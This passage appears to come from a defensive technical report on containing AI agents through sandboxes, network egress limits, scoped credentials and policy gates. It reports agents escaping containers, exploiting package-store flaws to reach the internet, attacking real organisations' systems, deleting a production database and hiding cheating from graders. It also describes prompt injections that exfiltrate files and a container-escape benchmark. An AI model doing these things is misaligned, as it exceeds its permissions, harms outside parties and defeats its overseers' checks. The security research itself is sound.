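On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to change one of Hugging Face's private repositories and opened a draft pull request. This triggered the repository's automated pipeline, which ran their code and sent a signal to the outside. The change never reached a release or a production system. The pipeline still ran code that nobody at Hugging Face had approved, which is how Goel says pipelines amplify privileges.

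The agents had to steal a key before they could change that private repository. An attacker wouldn't need a stolen key to target a pipeline whose coding agent reads pull requests from strangers, because anyone can write the text. How often such an attack would succeed depends on the model and on what the workflow lets it do, and the Hugging Face case provides no estimate of either.

### Goel's assumptions against the incidents

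Of Goel's four assumptions, the incidents put most strain on the one that the infrastructure works as designed.

| Incident | Infrastructure | Authority the agent used |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Worked as documented | A domain token valid for the whole account |
| ROME | No new flaw reported | Outbound network access and processors |
| Anthropic's evaluations | No new flaw, but the internet was open by mistake | Internet access, then the victims' credentials |
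| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents found and used new flaws | A shared credential, then credentials from users and from Hugging Face |

The PocketOS incident fits Goel's model best. The agent made a bad mistake while trying to solve a problem. Every component worked as documented, but the token's excess authority turned the mistake into a disaster. No attacker was involved, which Goel's model allows for.

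Anthropic's incidents fall into a gap in Goel's analysis, which excludes infrastructure bugs. The machines Claude ran on had no bug, but their configuration didn't match what Anthropic believed it had set up. This may be the more useful warning for deployers, since an analysis of an agent's authority is only as accurate as the description of the environment it starts from.

The Hugging Face intrusion contradicts the assumption. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential in early July, but the agents found another flaw within days, so removing excess authority helped less than Goel's account would predict. An analyst who listed the agents' permissions on 7 July and assumed the package store was secure would have wrongly concluded that the agents could not reach the internet.

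Each flaw's usefulness to an agent still depended on what the flawed system was permitted to do. The agent that took over its virtual machine on 9 July could not connect directly to the internet, because the network controls didn't depend on that machine. It escaped through Artifactory, the package store, which was the only service that needed outside access. The same flaws would not have let the agent out if the package store had had no internet connection, and OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this environment. Goel's advice to limit authority therefore still holds, but deployers also have to consider what an agent could do if any service it can reach were faulty.

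Goel's description of agents as "benign but fallible" is harder to test. The agents at OpenAI exceeded the intended scope of their task, but their training had rewarded similar behaviour, so in one sense they were doing what they had learnt. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, and also found that models sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs to hide their cheating from the automated grader. "Fallible" is a poor description of that, and of Opus 4.7, which recognised that a system belonged to a real company and continued to attack it. But OpenAI and Anthropic found no sign that the agents had any aim beyond completing the task. A threat model needs a category for agents like these, which are neither hostile nor merely careless.

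### Why the incidents give no rate

Nobody can tell from public cases how common such incidents are. Anthropic looked for its incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face only after Hugging Face published its own disclosure. A company that keeps poorer logs, or has no reason to search them, may have had similar incidents without knowing.

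Among runs with an open connection and an unreachable target, the conditions under which Claude went wrong, the rate could be far higher than six in 141,006 (about 1 in 23,500). That total counts runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and an agent that never had a working connection could not have attacked anyone. For production deletions, nobody has published even a comparable total.

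Each account also comes from a party with something at stake. Crane was in a dispute with Railway, had contacted lawyers and wrote the account before Railway recovered the data. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but staff would still have had to act on the alert, as with its claim about Auto-review.

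Most of the evidence also comes from agents without their usual protections. OpenAI's agents ran without its production filters, system prompts and automatic reviewer, and OpenAI's later tests suggest that these protections make a large difference. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the released versions' filters and monitoring, which Anthropic says would have blocked the attacks. ROME was still in training. Only the PocketOS agent was a released model in a commercial product, working on a routine task with its safety rules in place. The PocketOS incident is therefore the closest match to how most companies use agents, and it happened without an attacker or a software flaw.

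## Isolating the agent's code and network

A sandbox limits an agent in the same way whether an attacker has hijacked it, it has misread a request, or it is ignoring its limits to finish a task. A deployer has to isolate the agent's code from the host machine and control its outbound network traffic, because a gap in either protection can make the other ineffective.

### Kinds of sandbox

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or send network traffic. Its requests to the kernel are called system calls, and sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel receives them.

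| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | What must fail for code to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules on one process | The kernel, and any files and services the rules allow | The rules or the kernel |
| Container | The kernel | The container's settings, the software that runs it, or the kernel |
| Kernel emulated in user space | The kernel, but only behind a second one | The emulated kernel, then the host's |
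| Small virtual machine | The hardware | The hypervisor |
| Full virtual machine | The hardware, and often some folders | The hypervisor or the folder sharing |

Claude Code uses the lightest kind of sandbox. A shell command runs on the user's machine as an ordinary process, but the kernel refuses any request that the rules forbid. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this cut permission prompts by 84%, because most commands inside the sandbox need no approval. Such sandboxes also start quickly. *Sandlock* (2026), a Linux sandbox of this kind, has a design goal of starting in under 10 milliseconds. The weak point in Claude Code is a program outside the sandbox that decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can get that program to run a command without the sandbox.

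A container gives code its own view of files, processes and the network, but the host's kernel still handles its system calls. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects all of them. Much of a container's start-up time has little to do with isolation. *Readie* (2026) attributes long start-up times to loading the packages and data a script needs, and shortens start-up by copying a container from a snapshot that already has most of those packages and data.

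gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host. It intercepts the code's system calls and controls which host resources they can reach. Anthropic uses it for code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat product. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, puts the cost at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new network connection and 20 to 40% on sequential file reads. This hardly matters to an agent that waits up to three seconds for each reply from its model. A coding agent that compiles a large project reads many more files and would feel the cost more. *Sandlock* adds that gVisor can cause compatibility problems for some build tools.

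A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel should gain control of only the virtual machine. To reach the host, the attacker would also have to break the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machine and simulates its hardware. Small virtual machines, such as those that Amazon's Firecracker creates, have very few simulated devices, which leaves less code to attack. According to *SideKernel* (2026), Amazon uses Firecracker for two of its cloud services, and the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox use it too. *Tracekit Box* uses it as the strongest isolation that starts fast enough to give each job its own virtual machine.

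A full virtual machine simulates a whole computer. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside one. This made the agent slower to start, and if the virtual machine failed to start, the user had no agent to ask for help. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine, while the code that the agent executes still runs inside. The isolation also prevented companies' security software from seeing what the agent was doing. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

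The order from weakest to strongest is only approximate. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) lists logic errors and mistakes in tracking device state among the classes of flaw in simulated hardware. A full virtual machine simulates more hardware than a small one, so it may give an attacker more to exploit. *SideKernel* also leaves open how Seatbelt, the macOS mechanism that Claude Code uses, compares with a small virtual machine. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, but the kernel itself enforces Seatbelt's rules, so the answer depends on which attacks one expects.

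### Tests of container escape

Many open-source agents and developers' own tools run in ordinary Docker containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether models can break out of them. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 scenarios, each with a planted weakness. Four concern orchestration (the software that manages many containers at once), eight concern the software and settings that run a single container, and six concern the host's kernel.

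The researchers put each container inside a virtual machine and hid a line of text in the virtual machine's files. An agent that read the text had escaped the container but remained confined in the virtual machine. The agent had a shell, usually with administrator rights inside the container. The researchers told it to escape but did not tell it which weakness was present.

An expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others rated it independently, with substantial agreement. Nine models then attempted each scenario five times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best.

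| Difficulty | Scenarios | Typical weakness | Success of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Settings that give the container direct control over the host | Nearly all runs |
| 3 | 7 | Excess kernel privileges, or known flaws in the kernel or container software | 40% each |
| 4–5 | 5 | Known flaws that take research or several stages to exploit | None |

Opus 4.5 escaped in 49% of its runs overall. Given its results on the harder scenarios, it must have escaped in nearly all of its runs on the six easiest to reach that figure. Those six involve the kinds of mistakes people make when they set up a prototype in a hurry.

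The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of runs. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27%, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. However, GPT-5.2 stopped trying in 92% of its failed runs, so its score may understate its ability. When the researchers told the models what the weakness was, Opus 4.5's success rate on hard scenarios roughly doubled, while GPT-5's changed little. Success rose with the amount of computation, and many runs cost about $1, so an attacker can afford to try repeatedly.

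Marchand and colleagues soon updated these results. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. It failed in 14 of 90 runs, and in all 14 it had crashed the sandbox. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each escaped in about two-thirds of their runs. The newer models had a budget of 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original limit, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. Stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, have appeared since.

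The results show that a capable agent will probably find a known vulnerability in its container if one exists. While the researchers were developing the benchmark, models also found four unintended ways to the hidden text, two of them through default login credentials on the outer virtual machine. The results do not show how likely an agent is to escape a well-configured, fully updated container, because every scenario has a known vulnerability, the agent's task is to find it, and nobody is monitoring the agent.

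Marchand and colleagues advise deployers to treat a plain Docker container as insufficient by default. They cite similar advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends using at least a hypervisor, with containers inside it to remove further privileges.

### The escape from Claude Cowork

Even a virtual machine can fail to contain an agent if its settings give it too much access. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports a demonstration that security researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed on 23 July 2026. They connected one folder on a Mac to a Cowork session and sent a short message. The agent then escaped its virtual machine and could read and write files across the Mac, including credentials, without a permission prompt.

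The escape combined two weaknesses and did not require a flaw in the hypervisor. A flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel let the agent gain administrator rights inside the virtual machine. Those rights gave it write access to the Mac's file system, which was meant to be reserved for the virtual machine's administrator. Anthropic had written that the virtual machine could access only the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder on the host. According to the researchers, this was true only for ordinary users inside the virtual machine.

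Techzine reports that a patch for the kernel flaw had been available since mid-June, so an updated kernel would have blocked this route. The broad file access would have remained, and an attacker could have used it with a later kernel flaw.

Accomplish AI estimates that the escape could have affected about 500,000 macOS users who ran Cowork locally. SOCRadar, a security company, notes that the researchers tested it on their own Mac and that there is no confirmed use by attackers. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, but the next version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default. People who still run it locally have to secure it themselves.

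Three weeks earlier, SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) described two flaws in Cowork on Windows. One let an attacker escape the isolation, and the other let an attacker remove the network restrictions. Anthropic did not consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. That objection does not apply to the Mac demonstration, which needed only a message to the agent.

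### File boundaries

An agent needs some of the user's files to be useful, so most sandboxes deliberately give it access to a workspace folder. Cowork lets the user make this folder read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The software also has to check where a file really is, because a link inside the folder can point to a file outside it.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* names three controls that the company's security testers consider mandatory for coding agents:

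- **Limit egress.** If the agent can contact only known sites, an attacker who hijacks it cannot easily extract data or control the machine remotely.
- **Block writes outside the workspace.** Some files elsewhere run automatically, for instance when the user opens a terminal. A line the agent adds to one of them would later run outside the sandbox.
- **Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are.** An agent's settings can define commands that its harness runs, often outside the sandbox. NVIDIA would not let users approve such changes through the agent, so they would have to edit these files by hand.

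NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits. Operating-system rules apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started. A harness can inspect a command before running it, but it can't monitor what the command does once it runs. An agent may therefore be able to start a forbidden program through an allowed one. OpenCode's planning mode had a similar weakness because it blocked the file editor but not the shell.

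NVIDIA suggests tiered access for everyday use. A company blocks access to its most sensitive files, and users cannot override the block. The agent may freely read and write in its workspace, except for configuration files, and may carry out a few specific operations it needs elsewhere. Anything else requires the user's approval each time, because letting one approval cover all later actions of the same type would be too permissive.

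NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but does not require it. This makes sense if egress control works, since an agent can do little with a secret it cannot send anywhere. But if egress control has a gap, the agent can send out any secret it can read.

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a filter had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound network traffic would have reliably prevented the theft.

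The rule on configuration files stops the agent from altering them, but a harmful file may already be in a repository when the user downloads it. Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed to anything, in one case because Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading them. Other trusted software that acts on the agent's files can cause similar problems.

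### Limits for each tool call

NVIDIA's rules stay the same from one tool call to the next, but what counts as safe can change. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to copy a configuration file into a new project and then publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, so publishing the project leaks it. They saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku. Both actions are normal, and a fixed rule that blocked network access to prevent the leak would also stop the user from publishing anything.

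Researchers at Brown University propose limits that can change with each tool call. Their design starts from the tool's code, because the tool's description may be wrong. In their example, a tool's description says it only writes text to a file, but the tool also records the text's length for usage statistics. A program analyses everything the code could do, without running it, and finds both effects.

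This analysis can't determine which file the tool will write to, because the agent supplies the location when it calls the tool. If the user allows writing only in the workspace, the analysis alone would have to reject the tool. The tool's developer therefore puts a small sandbox around each operation that affects files or the network, and the sandbox checks the actual location when the agent calls the tool. A second analysis verifies that every such operation is inside a sandbox and that the developer has not changed the limits the sandbox receives.

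The tool's server sends a summary of these effects to the program that runs the agent. Before each call, that program compares the summary with the user's policy, then either refuses the call or sends it with limits that apply only to that call. In the example, it could limit the file operation to one folder. It would refuse the call because of the statistics unless the developer sandboxed that operation too or the policy explicitly allowed it.

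Adam and colleagues tried a prototype on one real tool server, where it correctly checked the sandboxes and found unprotected effects. The design is meant to handle careless or confused developers and doesn't cover someone who tampers with the server's machine. It also needs a way to prove that the server is running the code that was analyzed.

The design takes the user's policy as given, which leaves much of the GitHub problem unsolved because something still has to recognise that a particular file should not be published. It would also help less with a shell, which can do almost anything. It seems best suited to narrow-purpose tools whose developers have a reason to add the sandboxes.

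### Egress control

Egress control usually starts with default denial, where the sandbox refuses every connection unless a rule or a person permits it. Traffic passes through a proxy, which checks each request against an allowlist of permitted destinations. NVIDIA also advises deployers to restrict which DNS servers the sandbox can use to look up website addresses, because code can hide stolen data in these lookups.

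An attacker can steal data through a domain on the allowlist. Cowork's allowlist included the domain of Anthropic's API because Cowork cannot work without it. Anthropic learnt from an outside report that an attacker could put hidden instructions in a file in the user's workspace, together with a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only whether the destination was permitted.

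Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now considers it a grant of every function available at each permitted address. Its new proxy accepts API requests only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token. *Sandlock*'s rules can distinguish between types of request, so a deployer could allow downloads from a site but not uploads. In Cowork's case, this would have helped only if the agent never needed to upload files, because the important difference was whose account received the files.

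A cached mirror avoids some outside connections by keeping copies of packages or web pages inside the network. If people fill the mirror in advance and then disconnect it from the internet, an agent that takes it over gains no route out. But agents often need packages that nobody anticipated, so a mirror may fetch missing items on request. An agent that can control what such a mirror sends can reach the internet through it.

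Agents used the connection of OpenAI's package store in this way during the July intrusion. OpenAI also gave some agents centrally controlled access to internet content through a web cache. In May, agents used this cache to send write requests to Hugging Face with credentials they had found online, and then set up a relay there for further traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. A cache that could only return stored pages would not have sent those requests.

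An agent that can make a service act on its behalf can indirectly reach whatever that service can contact. A list of permitted destinations shows only what the agent can contact directly.

Anthropic advises deployers to be most suspicious of software they wrote themselves. Across its products, established hypervisors and system-call filters had been dependable, while its own proxy had failed. But OpenAI used another company's commercial product as its package store, and agents still found previously unknown flaws in it. Whether developers designed a program to withstand hostile code may matter more than how long it has been in use.

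### OpenAI's redesign

After the intrusion, OpenAI began rebuilding its research systems on the assumption that an agent might take over any single workload, service or machine, possibly through an unknown flaw. High-risk or untrusted model code must now run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two separate sets of network controls apply to that code, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster of machines. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

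High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service. They may use a cached internet service for specific workflows, and other research workloads need case-by-case permission to use it. Further controls are meant to stop an agent that has taken over a machine from changing its own network limits.

Virtual machines alone would not have prevented the July intrusion, because the containers already ran inside them and the way out was the package store. The work on supporting services therefore addresses that failure most directly. The two network layers would help if a different control failed, unless the same flaw or mistake affected both.

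The cached internet service is the most obvious remaining weak point, because it has to contact the outside world on behalf of code that OpenAI does not trust. Its safety depends on how strictly it limits what agents can send.

OpenAI is also building tools to test its defences with its own models and to shut down evaluations quickly. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Parts of the redesign were still under way when OpenAI described it in August. OpenAI aims for even a compromised cluster to have few or no paths outward, but it did not report test results showing that the design achieves this.

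### Grading a sandbox

Deployers have no generally accepted scale for comparing sandboxes. SandboxEscapeBench rates how hard particular weaknesses are to exploit, but it does not rate products. *AuthorityLens* counts what an agent's settings allow, without measuring how hard it would be to break through them.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) grades four products by its own criteria. One criterion is escape resistance, or how hard it is for untrusted code to reach the host's kernel. A product qualifies if it had no publicly recorded escape flaws during the study period and either undergoes continuous automated testing for flaws or strictly limits system calls. It fails if it had three or more such flaws and gives code unfiltered access to the host's kernel. Products in between can qualify with caveats.

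The self-hosted version of E2B qualified with caveats. It had the strictest limit on system calls but also had two new escape flaws in 2026. It failed a different criterion because it had been frozen for 399 days and had left a known flaw unpatched for at least 44 of those days. A deployer who checked only the type of sandbox, a small virtual machine, would have missed this.

Counting public flaws can mislead, because researchers find more of them in the products they examine most closely. A little-known product could have no reported flaws simply because nobody has looked. A grade for the product also would not cover mistakes in its setup. The Cowork escape depended on which files the virtual machine could reach, and the July intrusion depended on a service outside the sandbox.

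### Authority passed inside

Even a perfect sandbox does not limit how an agent can misuse authority it was deliberately given. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could damage everything in the workspace folder, however strong the virtual machine around it. The sandbox also does not limit a build pipeline that the agent is allowed to start.

A virtual machine would not have protected PocketOS's database if the domain token had been inside it and the network allowlist had included Railway. Such cases require a token with narrower permissions or keeping the token out of the agent's environment.

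## Limiting the authority the agent holds

### Credentials outside the agent's reach

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found its token in a file on a developer's machine. A deployer can prevent this by keeping secrets in a proxy outside the agent's execution environment. The agent sends its request without a key, and the proxy checks the request, adds the key, forwards the request and returns only the reply. Because the agent never holds the key, it can't leak it into a log or to an attacker.

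The agent can still use the key. If the proxy adds it to every request addressed to Railway, the agent can delete a production volume as easily as before. To prevent this, the deployer needs either a rule limiting which requests get the key or a key that can't delete volumes. The program that holds the keys also becomes an attractive target for attackers. Parkinson and colleagues treat tool servers as potentially hostile, partly because a server can do anything its credentials allow.

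Scoped tokens limit what an agent's credentials allow it to do. GitHub Apps, for example, can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. A system can also wait to issue a token until the agent needs it. Surapani and colleagues describe a sequence in which the agent starts with a credential that only proves which program is running. When the agent proposes a call, the issuer checks the user, the policy and the call, and then issues a token for that action.

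Expiry limits how long a stolen token remains useful, but it only roughly matches the length of the task. An agent with a one-hour token may finish in five minutes and keep the token for another 55, or still be working when it expires. Scopes, the permissions attached to a token, are also coarse. In OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act for a user, a scope such as "email.send" names an operation but not a recipient or a purpose. A newer extension can describe a single transaction in detail, but someone still has to translate "send the report to the team" into those details.

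### What on-behalf-of tokens change

Goel's enterprise agent has a different problem because every employee uses it with the company's credentials. The agent can instead exchange the employee's sign-in for an on-behalf-of token, which carries the employee's identity, so the code-hosting service applies that employee's permissions to the agent's requests.

Suppose a company has 400 repositories and an engineer may read 12 of them. If the agent uses the company's credentials, the engineer can get material from all 400 by asking the agent. With an on-behalf-of token, the agent can read only those 12 while it works for that engineer, even if a file contains a hidden instruction to read others.

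An on-behalf-of token limits the agent to its user's rights, which may still far exceed what the task needs. An agent summarising one repository needs access only to that one, but it could read all 12 that its user can access, or all 400 if the user is an administrator. Goel adds that these tokens preserve a record of who was responsible, but they require management infrastructure and leave the agent less autonomous than if it had its own long-lived identity. For instance, when a nightly maintenance job runs, there may be no signed-in employee for the agent to act on behalf of.

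### Gates at five levels

Policy gates can further restrict what the agent's credentials allow it to do. Surapani and colleagues name five levels at which least privilege should apply. The examples in the table are for an agent summarising this month's invoices from an inbox.

| Level | What the gate controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which tools the agent can see | It can search and read email but not send it |
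| Call | Whether the current step needs this tool | It can't open more messages once the summary is finished |
| Argument | The object, recipient, path or amount | It can open only this month's invoices |
| Data returned | How much of a result reaches the model | It sees the totals but not the bank account numbers |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent can do | A helper that adds up the totals can't make payments |

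Iyer and Babu propose Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which controls which tools the agent can see. Each tool has a contract that states what must be true before the agent can use it, what becomes true afterwards, how risky it is and which authorisations it requires. Before each step, the gate looks for a path of tool calls from the current state to the goal. It shows the agent the low-risk tools on that path immediately but hides riskier ones until their authorisations are in place. For example, the tool for sending an email stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

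The gate also favors safer paths by selecting the path with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the path's risk points. A low-risk tool has 0 points, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. At the default of λ = 2, the points for one high-risk tool add as much to the score as eight extra steps.

On Iyer and Babu's own benchmark, the gate never showed the agent an unauthorised high-risk tool, and targeted injections never led to a high-risk call. Tests with seven hosted models showed the same pattern. But the protection failed when an injection could forge an authorisation, which can happen if the text of an email can mark its sender as a confirmed recipient. The gate also can't prevent misuse of a tool once the agent can see it, such as sending the wrong file.

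### Progent's changing policy

Gates on calls and arguments can catch some of that misuse. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, check each call's tool name and arguments against a list of rules, and block any call that matches none. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

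1. The initial policy lets the agent search only for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted on the chat service Slack. The model proposes adding tools to read email, look up Slack details and post messages. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the model proposes allowing posts only to that name. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
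4. One of the recent messages tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the injection fools the model into proposing a rule that allows this, the change again needs approval. Without it, Progent blocks the call.

A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether a change expands the policy, so a mistake by the model can't silently give the agent more authority. A change that removes one permission and adds another must also count as an expansion, or a manipulated model could trade a harmless permission for a dangerous one.

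Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as office work and banking with planted injections, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful in both. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person would face far fewer requests than if they approved every call.

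However, those few requests are hard to judge. The solver cannot distinguish step 2 from step 4, since both add permissions because of an email's content. The approver has to recognise that Alice's request is legitimate and the other is not. Progent can instead automatically refuse all expansions, which makes Alice's task fail, or approve them all, which removes the protection against a manipulated model. Human approval alone does not solve this, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

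*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two further concerns about Progent. The first is that hostile tool results could lead its updates to loosen the policy, though this seems to refer to an earlier version without the solver's check. The second is that Progent checks only tool calls, so it would miss an attack on the agent's written answer. A false statement in a summary could still mislead the user.

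### SEAgent's rules about sequences

Checking each tool call separately can miss harm that comes from a sequence of calls. Ji and colleagues address this with SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, meaning that the system enforces rules the agent can't change. The deployer labels each tool, for instance by whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its action is and whether its results come from an unverified source. Agents and databases also get labels.

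SEAgent records which agents pass information to which others, and checks this record for forbidden paths before each tool call. One rule blocks moderately or highly sensitive actions that follow from unverified outside content. Suppose a text message tells a messaging agent to have the settings agent uninstall Slack. The settings agent never reads the message, but SEAgent can trace the request back to the message and block the removal.

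With correct labels, SEAgent stopped every attack in AgentDojo, where 39.1% had succeeded against an unprotected agent. But Ji and colleagues measured task performance on other benchmarks, so the result does not show how many AgentDojo tasks the protected agent could still complete. The rule about outside content would probably block the task from Alice's email, provided that email counts as unverified and posting on Slack as at least moderately sensitive.

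The SEAgent evaluation measured the effect on ordinary work with API-Bank, which tests whether an agent makes the right tool calls with the right arguments. In one version, the agent received the whole task at once. In the other, it needed information from earlier in the conversation, which SEAgent's memory module retrieved.

| Tools needed | Correct calls, whole task at once | Correct calls, with memory module | Time per task, with memory module |
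|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 77.8% | 1.8 s → 5.8 s |
| 2 | 79.3% → 71.3% | 74.4% → 50.0% | 1.8 s → 5.6 s |
| 3 or more | 63.4% → 67.9% | 66.7% → 77.8% | 2.0 s → 3.1 s |

Each pair compares the unprotected agent with SEAgent. With the memory module, the average fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, which Ji and colleagues do not consider a noticeable loss of usability, but SEAgent lost about a third of the correct calls on two-tool tasks. The memory module is a more likely cause than the rules, which wrongly flagged no two-tool tasks in the version without the module. The module also accounts for most of the delay, because checking the rules took only 3 to 6 milliseconds on average in another test.

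The rules wrongly flagged two longer tasks, in which the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an injection in an article could get past the rules.

SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids, so it needs less preparation for each task than Progent, which blocks any call that no rule allows. However, SEAgent offers little protection against an agent's mistakes. The PocketOS agent made its mistake without any hostile text, so a rule about unverified content would not have stopped it.

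### Returned data, sub-agents and where to check

A filter on returned data keeps unnecessary information from the model. If it removes a bank account number from an invoice before the model sees it, the agent can't reveal that number. But the filter has to take the task into account, because an agent that pays invoices needs the account number.

Delegation can accidentally widen an agent's authority. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed only to read and summarise invoices. A stranger emails a request for payment, and the agent passes it to a finance sub-agent without mentioning the read-only limit. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the request and has no way to detect that it began with a stranger's email.

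A macaroon, a token that its holder can restrict before passing it on, could prevent this. The main agent would add conditions such as "read only" or "this task only" before giving the token to the sub-agent, and the payment service would have to interpret and enforce these conditions. Surapani and colleagues describe agent-specific versions of macaroons as early proposals.

The invoice case also shows why a gate's location matters. A gate close to the model has access to the task and the steps so far, but the agent may be able to bypass it. Bypassing is much harder when the gate is at the payment service, but there it often receives only a valid credential. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several points, with enough information passed along for a sensible decision at the last one. AgenTRIM, another system they review, combines two of the levels. It first verifies what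 each tool actually does, then filters the tool list and validates calls at every step.

### Limits on combinations

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The agent in the GitHub demonstration had all three, and removing any one would have stopped the leak.

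Meta's Agents Rule of Two turns this into a limit on each session. As Parkinson and colleagues apply it, a session may combine at most two of these properties:

- The agent processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than its counterpart in the trifecta. An agent that can delete records but cannot send them out falls outside the trifecta, though the Rule of Two would still restrict it.

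Such a rule is simple enough to apply without predicting every step of a task. Some participants in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 developers who build agent products, already restrict combinations of tools to keep sensitive data out of inappropriate services. But an agent with only two of the properties can still do serious harm. For example, an agent satisfies the rule if it can read and delete a production database but never sees untrusted text, yet it can delete the database by mistake.

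The rule also prevents some useful work. A developer may want an agent to read the public discussion about a repository and then move private code into it, which requires all three properties. Splitting the work between two sessions helps only if the second session doesn't acquire all three as well. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the owner approve an exception for each use, or that a trusted step clean the material before a separate session receives it.

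### Designs that track where data came from

A more precise approach tracks which data influenced which action. Two designs, CaMeL and FIDES, have the agent write its plan as a program before starting the task. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a checker can then analyse this program to see where data would flow and whether the plan serves the user's goal.

CaMeL uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and decides which tools to call and in what order. The other processes text from emails, web pages and similar sources, but can't choose tools. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't add a step to the plan, even if neither model detects that it is hostile.

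It does require the request to be trustworthy and detailed enough to plan from, and the tools to have clear meanings. A plan that calls a payment tool shows what it will do, but a browser agent's plan may consist of clicks and keystrokes, which show very little. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a browser sandbox that checks the messages sent to the website instead of the clicks and keystrokes. A message that posts a comment has a recognisable form however the agent clicks, but the sandbox needs information from the site's developers to interpret it.

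Even when an agent's steps are fixed in advance, an attacker can still change the values passed to them. In Ji and colleagues' front-door attack on CaMeL, a tampered message supplied the wrong ID. Tracking the source of the ID would not necessarily have helped, because the homeowner had told the agent to take it from that message. The system would have needed another way to verify the ID.

Planning in advance also excludes tasks whose steps the agent has to discover. If the request is only to do what Alice's email asks, the agent cannot plan the work without reading the email. The system must either let the email influence the plan, which weakens the guarantee, or leave the task unfinished.

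Ji and colleagues' tests of a related design, IsolateGPT, give some idea of how much CaMeL might interfere with legitimate tasks. IsolateGPT also makes a plan first and flags tool calls outside it, and it reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.1% to 0.8%. But on API-Bank tasks that needed two tools, correct calls fell from 79.3% to 37.3%, and it wrongly flagged 18.3% of the tasks as attacks. These figures should not be used as estimates for CaMeL, because it works differently and they come from the developers of a competing system.

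### Authority that ends with the subtask

Even permissions that suit a task can remain available after the step that needed them is over. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem and presents PORTICO, a system that gives a coding agent temporary access and then withdraws it.

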